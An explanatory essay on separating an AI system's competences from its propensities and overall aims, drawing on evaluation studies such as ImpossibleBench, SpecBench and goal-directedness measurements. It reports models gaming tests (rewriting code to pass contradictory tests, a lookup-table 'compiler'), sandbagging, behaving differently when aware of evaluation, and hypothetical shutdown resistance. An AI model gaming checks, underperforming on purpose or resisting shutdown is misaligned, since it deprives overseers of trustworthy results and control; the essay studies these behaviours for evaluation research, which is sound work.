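# Evaluating an AI system's competences separately from its overall aims

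## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it aims at?

Evaluating an AI system means testing it to find out how it behaves. Most evaluations measure ability, such as whether a system can solve a kind of equation or translate a contract. A smaller, newer group of tests measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice, and some researchers also ask whether a system has goals that guide everything it does. Researchers can often show that a system reliably does a certain thing even though experts still dispute what it aims at, or whether it aims at anything. Much of the practice of AI safety depends on whether researchers can rely on such findings before that dispute is settled.

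Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools. Developers commonly make one by wrapping a language model in further software called a scaffold, which feeds the model information from its surroundings and turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*).

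### A coding agent and two observers

Suppose a software company gives an agent a backlog of bugs. Each bug comes with a written description of what the program should do and a set of unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives the right output. After a month, nearly every bug is gone. Two engineers review the work, and both expect the agent to fix the next bug too. But one thinks the agent wants to help the team, while her colleague thinks it wants the tests to pass. Sometimes he thinks it wants nothing, and that "want" is the wrong word for software that continues text.

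The month of fixed bugs can't show whether an agent aims to help or to pass tests, because both aims lead to much the same code as long as the tests agree with the written description. Telling them apart requires a situation where the two aims lead to different code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such situations by altering the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradict the description. In one problem, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. No honest solution can pass, so *ImpossibleBench* calls the pass rate on these problems the cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on realistic projects with many files, where a single expected value had been changed and the model was instructed to put the description first.

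That seems to support the colleague. But the researchers also varied the prompt on a set of shorter problems. Two loose versions told the model to implement the function as specified and leave the tests alone. The strictest version told it to stop and report any test that contradicted the description, and not to change the code to fit the test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loose wording to 1% with the strict wording. The same changes made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores on the unaltered problems.

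So the measured ability did not change, while the behaviour under conflict went from one extreme to the other. An engineer who says that GPT-5 wanted to pass the tests has to explain how a few sentences removed that desire, and one who says that it wanted to help has to explain the 92% rate. Both also have trouble explaining the larger projects, where the strict wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54% in a comparable comparison. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may score quite differently. Still, the results are consistent with what both engineers agreed on, that the agent can fix bugs.

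### Competence, propensity and aim

A *competence*, or capability, is what a system would reliably succeed at, under suitable conditions, if its output were directed at the task. *Performance* is what the system does on a given occasion. If an agent botches a repair because the scaffold cut off half of the file, its performance was poor but its competence hasn't changed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, with competence as the possession of a capability and performance as its successful manifestation.

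A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it could do several things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but decline to. It can therefore have a capability without the matching propensity. Writing code to satisfy a faulty test is also a propensity, since the model could have reported the test instead.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, a statistical model of test-taking, in which the probability of success on a task is

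$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)).$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between the two, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity it can hurt to have too much or too little, so the authors give each task a lower limit and an upper limit and multiply two such curves:

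$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and the constant A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 halfway between the limits. The curve is also steeper when the limits lie close together. If the upper limit goes to infinity, too much of the tendency does no harm, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

In their example, a system that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will make it choose red. In both cases, the system may still be able to count.

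A goal is something more than a competence or a propensity. An *assigned goal* is what a prompt or a user gives the system for a single task, such as fixing this bug. An *overall aim* is a goal said to explain a system's behaviour across many tasks and contexts, and it is what the two engineers are arguing about. The colleague's doubt about the word "want" need not end the argument, because some authors set a low bar for having a goal. For Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a system has certain goals if attributing them to it is useful for predicting how it tends to behave. By that standard, the engineers can ask which attribution better predicts the agent's behaviour without settling whether it feels anything.

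A *local claim* concerns a system's behaviour on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, such as "With this scaffold, the agent fixes nine in ten bugs of this type." A *global claim* is a claim that the system has an overall aim. Local claims can be about tendencies as well as abilities. GPT-5's 92% is a finding about a tendency, and it is local because it covers one model, one family of problems and one wording of the prompt. To infer an overall aim from it, someone would have to name a goal that explains both the 92% and the 1%, as well as what the model does when nobody has asked it for code.

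Most of the propensities that researchers have measured so far are local, or nearly so. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds further traits, which a team of AI researchers and psychologists selected from earlier psychometric work on AI. A preference for red helps predict how a system chooses between coloured objects, but it would be strange to call it the system's aim.

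### Capability evaluations and alignment evaluations

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, drew a matching distinction between two kinds of test in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. His example is autonomous replication, where the test is whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help if it were actively trying to. An *alignment evaluation* tests under what circumstances a model would try to do something, for instance whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

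Both definitions depend on the word "trying", which must itself be analysed before anyone can apply it to a language model. An evaluator must also make different assumptions for each definition before trusting the result, and Hubinger thought the assumptions for alignment were much harder to meet than those for capability.

An alignment evaluation, in this sense, tests how a model behaves in particular circumstances, and its result is likewise limited to those circumstances. Suppose a model tries to avoid shutdown in four test scenarios out of a hundred. This shows a propensity, possibly an alarming one, but it doesn't establish an overall aim. The model might have a settled wish to survive, or it might have no overall aim and those four scenarios happened to resemble stories in which a machine resists shutdown. Researchers can therefore complete an alignment evaluation competently and still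 disagree about the model's overall aim.

### Three unknowns in every observation

A system's behaviour on a given occasion depends on its abilities, its aims and the circumstances, but an observer sees only the behaviour. In principle, a little more of one factor can make up for a little less of another and produce the same behaviour, so a single observation cannot determine any of the three.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a good case because the paper's own interpretation of its results is open to dispute. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent could see one set of tests that checked features one at a time, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might cover joining two tables or grouping rows,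 and a hidden test would run a query that did both. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, for instance, the gap between the two sets was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points.

The paper defines this gap as a measure of *reward hacking*, meaning that a system satisfies the measure of success while missing its purpose. It argues that a compliant program would pass both sets, so any gap reflects gaming and is therefore a fact about the agent's aims. Yet the paper also reports that weaker models had larger gaps, and an agent that tried its best to build a working database but lacked the skill to make the parts fit together would produce the same kind of gap. Some individual failures do look like gaming at any level of skill. One agent submitted a "compiler" of 2,900 lines that was really a lookup table of the test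 inputs. Even this leaves open whether the agent could have written a real compiler had it tried.

A model's circumstances can mislead an observer about its aims just as badly. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating dropped to nearly zero, but that is not evidence that the models had become more honest. When they instead let an agent hand a faulty task to a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate in one set-up fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

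A model's behaviour can also differ with *evaluation awareness*, its recognition that it is being tested, as *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

When they can, researchers avoid this difficulty by holding two of the factors fixed and varying the third. *ImpossibleBench* rules out honest ability by using tasks that have no honest solution. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues deliberately wrote easy questions, so that a wrong answer would point to a tendency. Capability evaluators, by contrast, use prompts or extra training to try to direct the model's output at the task.

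If a model repeatedly succeeds on a well-made test, it has the ability, almost whatever its aims are. Failure shows that it lacks the ability only if it was trying. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise the same problem when measuring goals, since consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal. They also worry that a system with bad goals could behave well when good behaviour served those goals. Their agent, a language model moving through a grid of walls towards a target square, chose worse moves as the grids grew larger. That decline more plausibly reflects limited ability than a weaker goal.

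Partly for this reason, they also looked inside the model with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it works). Their probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate cues to the positions of the agent and the target. This is evidence about what the model represents, but whether such evidence can reveal an overall aim is a separate question.

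### Three claims about separation

The claim that competence can be evaluated separately from aims may mean at least three things, and people who argue about it don't always mean the same one.

The *definition claim* is that one can define a competence without mentioning any overall aim. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluations of generative models should begin from a clear definition of capability, which assumes that one exists. The usual definitions mention trying, or output directed at a task, and so include a goal that lasts for the length of the task. The definition claim holds as long as they include no further goal.

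The *measurement claim* is that evaluators can find out whether a system has a competence without first settling what its overall aim is. This is a stronger claim than that the competence can be defined without reference to the aim. For example, a conscript who wants to go home might misread an eye chart on purpose. Good eyesight can be defined without reference to that wish, but the chart measures it only if he cooperates. The army doctor can get around this by examining the eye itself. In AI evaluation, deliberately performing below one's competence on a test is called *sandbagging*, and it is an open question whether evaluators have an equally good way around it.

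The *sufficiency claim* is that measured competences are enough to predict what a system will do, or enough to justify deploying it. But a conscript's eyesight, however accurately measured, doesn't predict whether he will desert. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The bias makes its assignments worse than they could be, and no test of its planning ability would have predicted in what way. In their experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

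Sometimes it does seem enough to know what a model can do. Hubinger sketched a deliberately simplified scheme in which developers run capability evaluations first. If these indicate that the next model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, developers may train it without evaluating its aims. If it might be able to, they also need alignment evaluations, and if those don't give them confidence either, they stop training larger models. In 2023 he judged that most models still couldn't cause a catastrophe, and he expected that to change.

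The scheme also shows how the sufficiency claim can hold when the measurement claim fails. A model too weak to do serious harm can't cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims, but a developer who can't rule out sandbagging doesn't know that the model is that weak.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says providers must look at sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate. The law firm BCLP reports that the code's appendix lists "misalignment with human intent" as one of these propensities, alongside discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. A provider could presumably report on each propensity separately without ever taking a position on what its model aims at overall.

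## What shows that a model has a competence?

To test for a competence, an evaluator has to tell whether a model's output is directed at the task. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with people. One proposal, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the 1910s, is that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapted this idea to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

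The background conditions are everything around the model that an evaluator can vary, such as the wording of the prompt or the way software picks each word from the model's probabilities. The two philosophers develop the rest of the definition by examining what goes wrong with simpler ones. Their example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

### Luck, bad light and memorised vases

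If Kevin correctly identifies one forged vase, that shows very little about his ability to spot forgeries, because he could have guessed. He has to get it right across a range of vases. A single correct answer from a model is weak evidence for the same reason. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every word at random, and it has some chance of producing any answer a real language model gives. How reliable a model has to be depends on the capability. If the worry is that a model can produce hate speech, a single success may be enough to cause concern.

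Now suppose Kevin fails, but the room is dark. The darkness hurts his performance without changing his competence. Language models' performance also varies a great deal with the conditions. A few worked examples in the prompt raise scores on many tasks, and "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests that they normally refuse. It is more natural to say that the evaluator has found a better way to bring out an ability than that the model has gained one.

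These two points suggest a simple definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners have something like this in mind. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, and likewise includes no condition about trying.

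But Kevin could pass every test of this kind and still be unable to spot a forgery. He may remember these vases and their labels from before. Or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones.

Researchers have found language models using shortcuts on tests and memorising test data. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues showed that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. Both models are old now, but memorisation remains a problem for any model whose developer keeps the training data private, because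 outsiders can't check whether the data includes the test.

### What is 23 + 34?

A user asks a model, "What is 23 + 34?" and gets 57. Another user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and also gets 57. A third asks the model to answer any question with a random number between 50 and 60, then asks for the same sum and happens to get 57. All three answers are correct, but only the first looks like evidence that the model can add.

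Harding and Sharadin separate these cases by changing the input. A relevant change alters the problem, such as replacing 23 with 24, while an irrelevant change alters only the wording, such as writing "plus" instead of the symbol. If the output is directed at addition, it should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the wording does.

| Prompt | Expected output if 23 becomes 24 | Expected output if "+" becomes "plus" |
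|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 58 | 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | 57 | 57 |
| The request for a random number, then the question | Any number in the range | Any number in the range |

An evaluator can identify the obedient model from the middle column and usually the random one from the last. A truly random number from 50 to 60 would be 57 again about one time in eleven, so the evaluator should try several wordings. The evaluator can also directly test the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number the user asked for. If it is, changing the number in the instruction should change the output, and replacing "output" with "say" should not.

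A wrong answer can still show that a model is attempting the task. Suppose a model omits the carry and gives 52 for 27 + 35. If its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording of the question, it is attempting addition and getting it wrong, so the error counts against its competence at addition.

Taken literally, the test is a little too loose, because a model that multiplied the two numbers would also pass. It would give 782 for 23 and 34, and 816 for 24 and 34, however the user worded the question. An evaluator can fix this by finding a change for which the rival explanations predict different results. Changing 23 + 34 to 22 + 35 works here, because the sum stays at 57 while the product falls to 770.

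In the full protocol, which builds on this test, the evaluator writes many problems and gives them to the model under several sets of background conditions. She discards each output that fails a test, fixed in advance, of whether the model was trying. The model has the competence if, and only if, the remaining outputs are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. An ordinary benchmark, which scores answers to a fixed set of problems, doesn't discard outputs this way, so it counts a refusal as a wrong answer and a 57 produced on demand as a right one.

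Separating attempts from successes also helps explain how different techniques affect a model. On this account, worked examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does attempt the task. Training on human feedback mostly changes which tasks a model attempts. A model trained this way produces hate speech far less often, but a little further training can undo the effect, so the model probably still had the ability. A fair comparison of two models may require different prompts, because the wording that works best for one may make the other perform worse.

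### An aim that lasts as long as the sum

The aim in this definition is minimal and ends when the model has given the sum. Harding and Sharadin don't rely on the word "trying". They require only that the description "it is adding" predicts the model's output under changed inputs better than alternative descriptions do. They take no position on whether a future model might be a real agent.

It also doesn't matter why a model adds. A model that adds to please the user and a model that adds to win her trust for a later scheme both give 58 when 23 becomes 24. From these answers alone, an evaluator can tell that both models can add but learns nothing about the scheme.

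The two engineers who disagree about their coding agent could use the same method. *ImpossibleBench* in effect applies this kind of perturbation by altering the tests, which can show whether a particular piece of code was written to follow the description or to pass the tests. The engineers could agree on that for every piece of code and still disagree about the agent's overall aims.

This is good support for the claim that one can define a competence without mentioning an overall aim. Measuring the competence is harder, even for models that don't underperform on purpose.

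### What the protocol can miss

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 1,000 questions about dangerous chemistry, and it refuses all but twelve and answers those twelve correctly. Its score on the questions it answered is perfect, but a model that fails one time in five would still get twelve in a row right about 7% of the time. The twelve questions may also have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution about claiming that a model has an ability when it attempts only a narrow range of problems.

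The extreme case is a model that never tries. Training might work so well, for example, that no prompt could get the model to produce hate speech. Most people would say the model has lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, or might have no clear truth value. One repair is to require that some action be practically available to the model, meaning that the model is reasonably likely to do it, and that trying to do it would typically lead to success. An evaluator could also fine-tune the model lightly. If a tiny amount of extra training makes it succeed, the original probably had the ability already. This evidence is indirect, because on this view the fine-tuned model is strictly a new model.

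Discarding outputs can also hide failures. Suppose a model multiplies two-digit numbers well but does badly on six-digit ones, giving a different wrong answer each time someone rewords the question. Because those answers change when only the wording does, they fail the test for trying, and the evaluator discards them. Most of the remaining answers are correct, so she credits the model with a general competence in multiplication when it is competent only with small numbers. To guard against this, she can report how many outputs she discarded and from which kinds of problem.

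This test is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any rewording of the source text changes the correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try.

A test set may also fail to match the model's eventual use. A model that will mostly sort reviews of romantic comedies into positive and negative should be tested mostly on such reviews. But a narrow use can make a limited ability good enough. Kevin, with his memorised vases, could work for an auctioneer who handles only those vases. He would have the ability in that job, though not in general.

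Finally, no test of behaviour can separate two tasks that always have the same outputs. Suppose a model adds by looking up sums in a table of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that a model relying on a giant lookup table would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases. But this table covers every case in its range, so the model passes every perturbation that stays within it. Harding and Sharadin allow that Kevin can detect forgeries if his rule of thumb gives the right answer on every vase, so they would presumably grant the model a competence in two-digit addition. Most of this disagreement goes away once the claim states its range. But an evaluator who wants to predict the model's answer to 112 + 9 still needs to know whether it looks sums up or calculates them.

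### When to explain away a failure, and when a success

Researchers are often more willing to explain away a model's successes than its failures. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that failure on a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested. A model can also fail because the test requires some other skill. Hu and Frank, for instance, tested whether models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked the model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, and they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the probability test, since the direct question also requires the separate skill of judging sentences.

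Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation to show a competence. Geiping and colleagues built one that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for her glow-stick lamps because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". In other cases, a second mechanism can hide the competence. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had already formed a general method for a kind of addition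 while leftover memorised answers were still lowering its test scores.

It isn't always clear what counts as an extra demand. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which the models did badly without a tool. Almost any failure can be explained away like this, so such explanations should be tested. If counting is the obstacle, the failures should largely disappear when the model can use a tool to count.

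Other researchers worry more about being misled by successes, because people readily see minds in machines. In the 1960s, some users took ELIZA, a simple program, for a therapist. Some critics therefore hold that behaviour provides no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. Rushing (2024) states this rule in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* to argue against it.

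Let H be the hypothesis that a system has the ability, E its success on a test, and A the theoretical feature. According to the rule, success alone changes nothing:

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H).$$

Success and failure do count once the evaluator knows whether the feature is there, and the feature makes success more telling:

$$P(H \mid E, A) > P(H \mid A), \quad P(H \mid \neg E, \neg A) < P(H \mid \neg A), \quad P(H \mid E, A) > P(H \mid E).$$

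Rushing shows that these conditions together imply

$$P(A \mid \neg E) > P(A \mid E).$$

A system's success at a task is some evidence that it has the relevant ability. Success makes the ability more likely among systems whose words are connected to the world, and also among systems whose words are not. It could make no difference overall only if it also made that connection less likely. A rubbish bin that fails to answer a question would then be more likely to have words connected to the world than one that answers it, which is absurd. The strength of this evidence depends on how well rival explanations predict the same behaviour, and perturbations are one way to find out.

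### How a model adds

An evaluator can also look at how a model gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a network performs, and their most convincing experiments are interventions. In *patching*, they copy part of a model's internal activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes as their theory predicts. Finding information inside a model is weaker evidence, because the model may not use it.

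A model's computation may be very different from a person's. Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from ours. For example, people learn to carry the one when they add. *MIB* (2025) used interventions to look for this method in language models and concluded that they may have no "carry-the-one" variable. It remains an open question whether the models have some other general method for addition.

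In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of a competence in addition. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the best, Llama-3.1-8B, got 98% right. That score doesn't rule out a memorized table of answers, since such a table would cover every sum in the test. But inside the models, each number seemed to have a position on a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 23 is at 3 and 34 is at 4, and adding them means rotating to 7. On the circle with period 100, adding them means rotating to 57.

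To check that the models used these dials, the researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its dial positions with those for the right number. This moved the model towards the right answer nearly as well as copying the whole internal state at that point. They couldn't isolate the exact step that combines the two positions, and they accept that the model may use this method alongside others.

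In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds months in questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. It does not move six places round a circle, as one might have guessed from earlier work showing that models represent the months in a circle.

The evidence comes from patching activations in both directions. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, it tended to output 14. Month questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month.

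They then traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer instead cut it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also helped with tasks involving weekdays and hours, which would be unlikely if the model had memorised a separate set of answers for each task.

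The model's mistakes are just as informative. Llama often got questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. For the month questions it answered incorrectly, patching recovered the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. The model had often done the sum and then failed to turn it into a month. A test that marks only the final answer would record a failure, while the intervention shows which step went wrong. The researchers did not need a view on what Llama aims at overall.

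Feucht and colleagues studied one small model and one narrow family of tasks, and they did not work out how the model turns totals into months. It is uncertain how far such findings extend, even for addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that carrying remains difficult even for frontier models, and questions whether the mechanisms found so far actually produce the models' answers.

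A well-structured internal representation does not guarantee a general ability. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes work on a small Llama model trained further on arithmetic. The model's internal representations of numbers improved, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. It may have failed to represent the longer numbers or failed to add them, since a longer sum tests both. In one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, the representation of numbers changed abruptly at 100, so an evaluator who knows how that model computes 23 + 34 would still have to test it on 112 + 9.

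## Can the pursuit of an assigned goal be measured apart from ability?

A model that adds well when a sum is its only task may add carelessly when the sum is one step in a longer job. A test of addition alone would miss this, and a bad result on the whole job wouldn't show whether the model lacked the skill or failed to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define *goal-directedness* as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Some other researchers define it by how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, but that definition mixes up having a goal with having the skill to reach it.

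Psychologists have a similar problem with people. One of their tests asks people to rearrange letters into words, includes some sets of letters that make no word at all, and records how long people keep trying. Everitt and colleagues instead compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

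R is the return, the model's result on the task, such as the height of a tower it builds. E is the average over many attempts. The three returns are what the model gets, what random choices would get, and what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

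### Building towers

The tasks take place in a simple text-based world of blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings vary around the true height with a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The instructions say that the readings are noisy and that taking several helps.

Repeated measurement helps a lot when the blocks are close in height. Suppose one is 8 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm. A model that measures each block once will mistake the shorter one for the taller about a third of the time. If it averages nine measurements of each, it will make that mistake only about one time in ten.

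| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
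| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the software replaces about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adds a passage from Wikipedia to about a fifth of its replies. The tasks are otherwise fairly simple, since even five blocks can be divided between two towers in only 15 ways.

To find out how well a model could do, the researchers test each ability on its own. For Information Gathering, they ask the model for the height of a single block and record the error in its answer. Then they simulate an agent that estimates heights this well and makes no other mistakes. Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.2 and 7.9 cm. The simulation adds to each an error drawn at random from the model's record. If the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2, the estimates are 9.1, 7.9 and 8.1. The simulated agent therefore stacks the first and third blocks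 and gets a tower of 16.9 cm, although the tallest two-block tower would have been 17.2 cm. The average over 10,000 such rounds is the return the model would get if it fully used its abilities. For the other tasks, the simulation also accounts for how many arrangements the model can generate and how often it makes mistakes in comparing or building them.

Now take an invented model whose towers average 16.2 cm. Two blocks picked at random average 15 cm, and the simulation gives 17 cm for full use. The model's score is

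$$GD = \frac{16.2 - 15}{17 - 15} = 0.6.$$

With five blocks, an agent that knew every height exactly would average 17.5 cm, and the model would score only 0.48 by that standard. It scores 0.6 because the formula accounts for the model's imperfect measurements.

### Fewer measurements in a bigger job

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. They also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies.

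Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took none and built towers that were not the best available.

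Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, though. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising of four blocks four times each and the others only once, and it built the tallest possible tower. Finding the two tallest blocks doesn't require exact heights for the others. Skipping those measurements doesn't in itself lower the score, because the formula uses the tower's height and not the number of measurements. But most of the models that measured less also built worse towers than they could have.

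The goal-directedness scores clearly differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they scored very high because they did about as well as their subtask results predicted.

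A more mundane explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they handled the whole task themselves, so length can't be the full explanation, though it did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash in some conditions. The models could still be weak at planning, because they didn't have to decide what to do next when led through the steps. The researchers also read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though in three of the four tasks they had needed prompting to recognise that their first arrangement might not be the best.

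Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the Information Gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. The order was also similar on a separate test in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a general property of a model. They may be right, but all of these tests involve blocks, and they say that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Even an established measure would be measuring a trait like diligence, which is compatible with almost any overall aim.

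### A model that is careless everywhere

The estimate of ability is the weak point. The researchers infer a model's ability from its performance on the subtasks, which works only if the model uses its full ability there.

Suppose the invented model also stops measuring too early when asked for just one height. Its errors are then larger than they need to be, so the simulated agent picks worse blocks, and the simulated height for full use of its abilities falls from 17 cm to 16.5 cm. The score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, though the model's towers are no taller. If the model is exactly as careless on the subtask as on the whole task, the simulation gives 16.2 cm and the score is 1. So the measure can't distinguish a model that is equally careless everywhere from one that always does its best.

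Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks do. They argue that their results support this assumption, because if it were false, either the models would all have scored 1 or the length of the conversation would explain the drop. I don't think this argument is enough to justify the estimate of ability, because it shows that models used more of their ability on the subtasks than on the larger tasks, but not that they used all of it.

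The paper itself gives a reason for doubt. It also uses the number of measurements on the height subtask as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, because the model can stop at any point and each further measurement helps less than the one before. With one exception, the models with lower goal-directedness scores also tended to stop measuring earlier. But the paper uses the same subtask to estimate the models' ability. If the less persistent models took too few measurements, the paper underestimated their ability, and their true goal-directedness scores are lower than the published ones.

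Low scores are therefore easier to trust than high ones. A model that scores 0.6 has shown on the subtasks that it can do better, unless the larger task requires some further skill, such as planning, that no subtask tested. A model that scores 1 may have been careless on both the subtasks and the larger task. An evaluator could check for this by telling the model to measure the block twenty times and average the results. If its error shrinks a lot, the first estimate of its ability was too low. Sandbagging on the subtasks would inflate the score in the same way, and a better prompt might not prevent it.

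Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that comparing a model with the best it could do might in theory avoid some problems of purely behavioural definitions. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so it behaves just as the most determined cheese-seeking stone would. In the formula, the stone gets the same return whether it uses its abilities fully or chooses at random, so the denominator is zero and the stone gets no score, which seems right.

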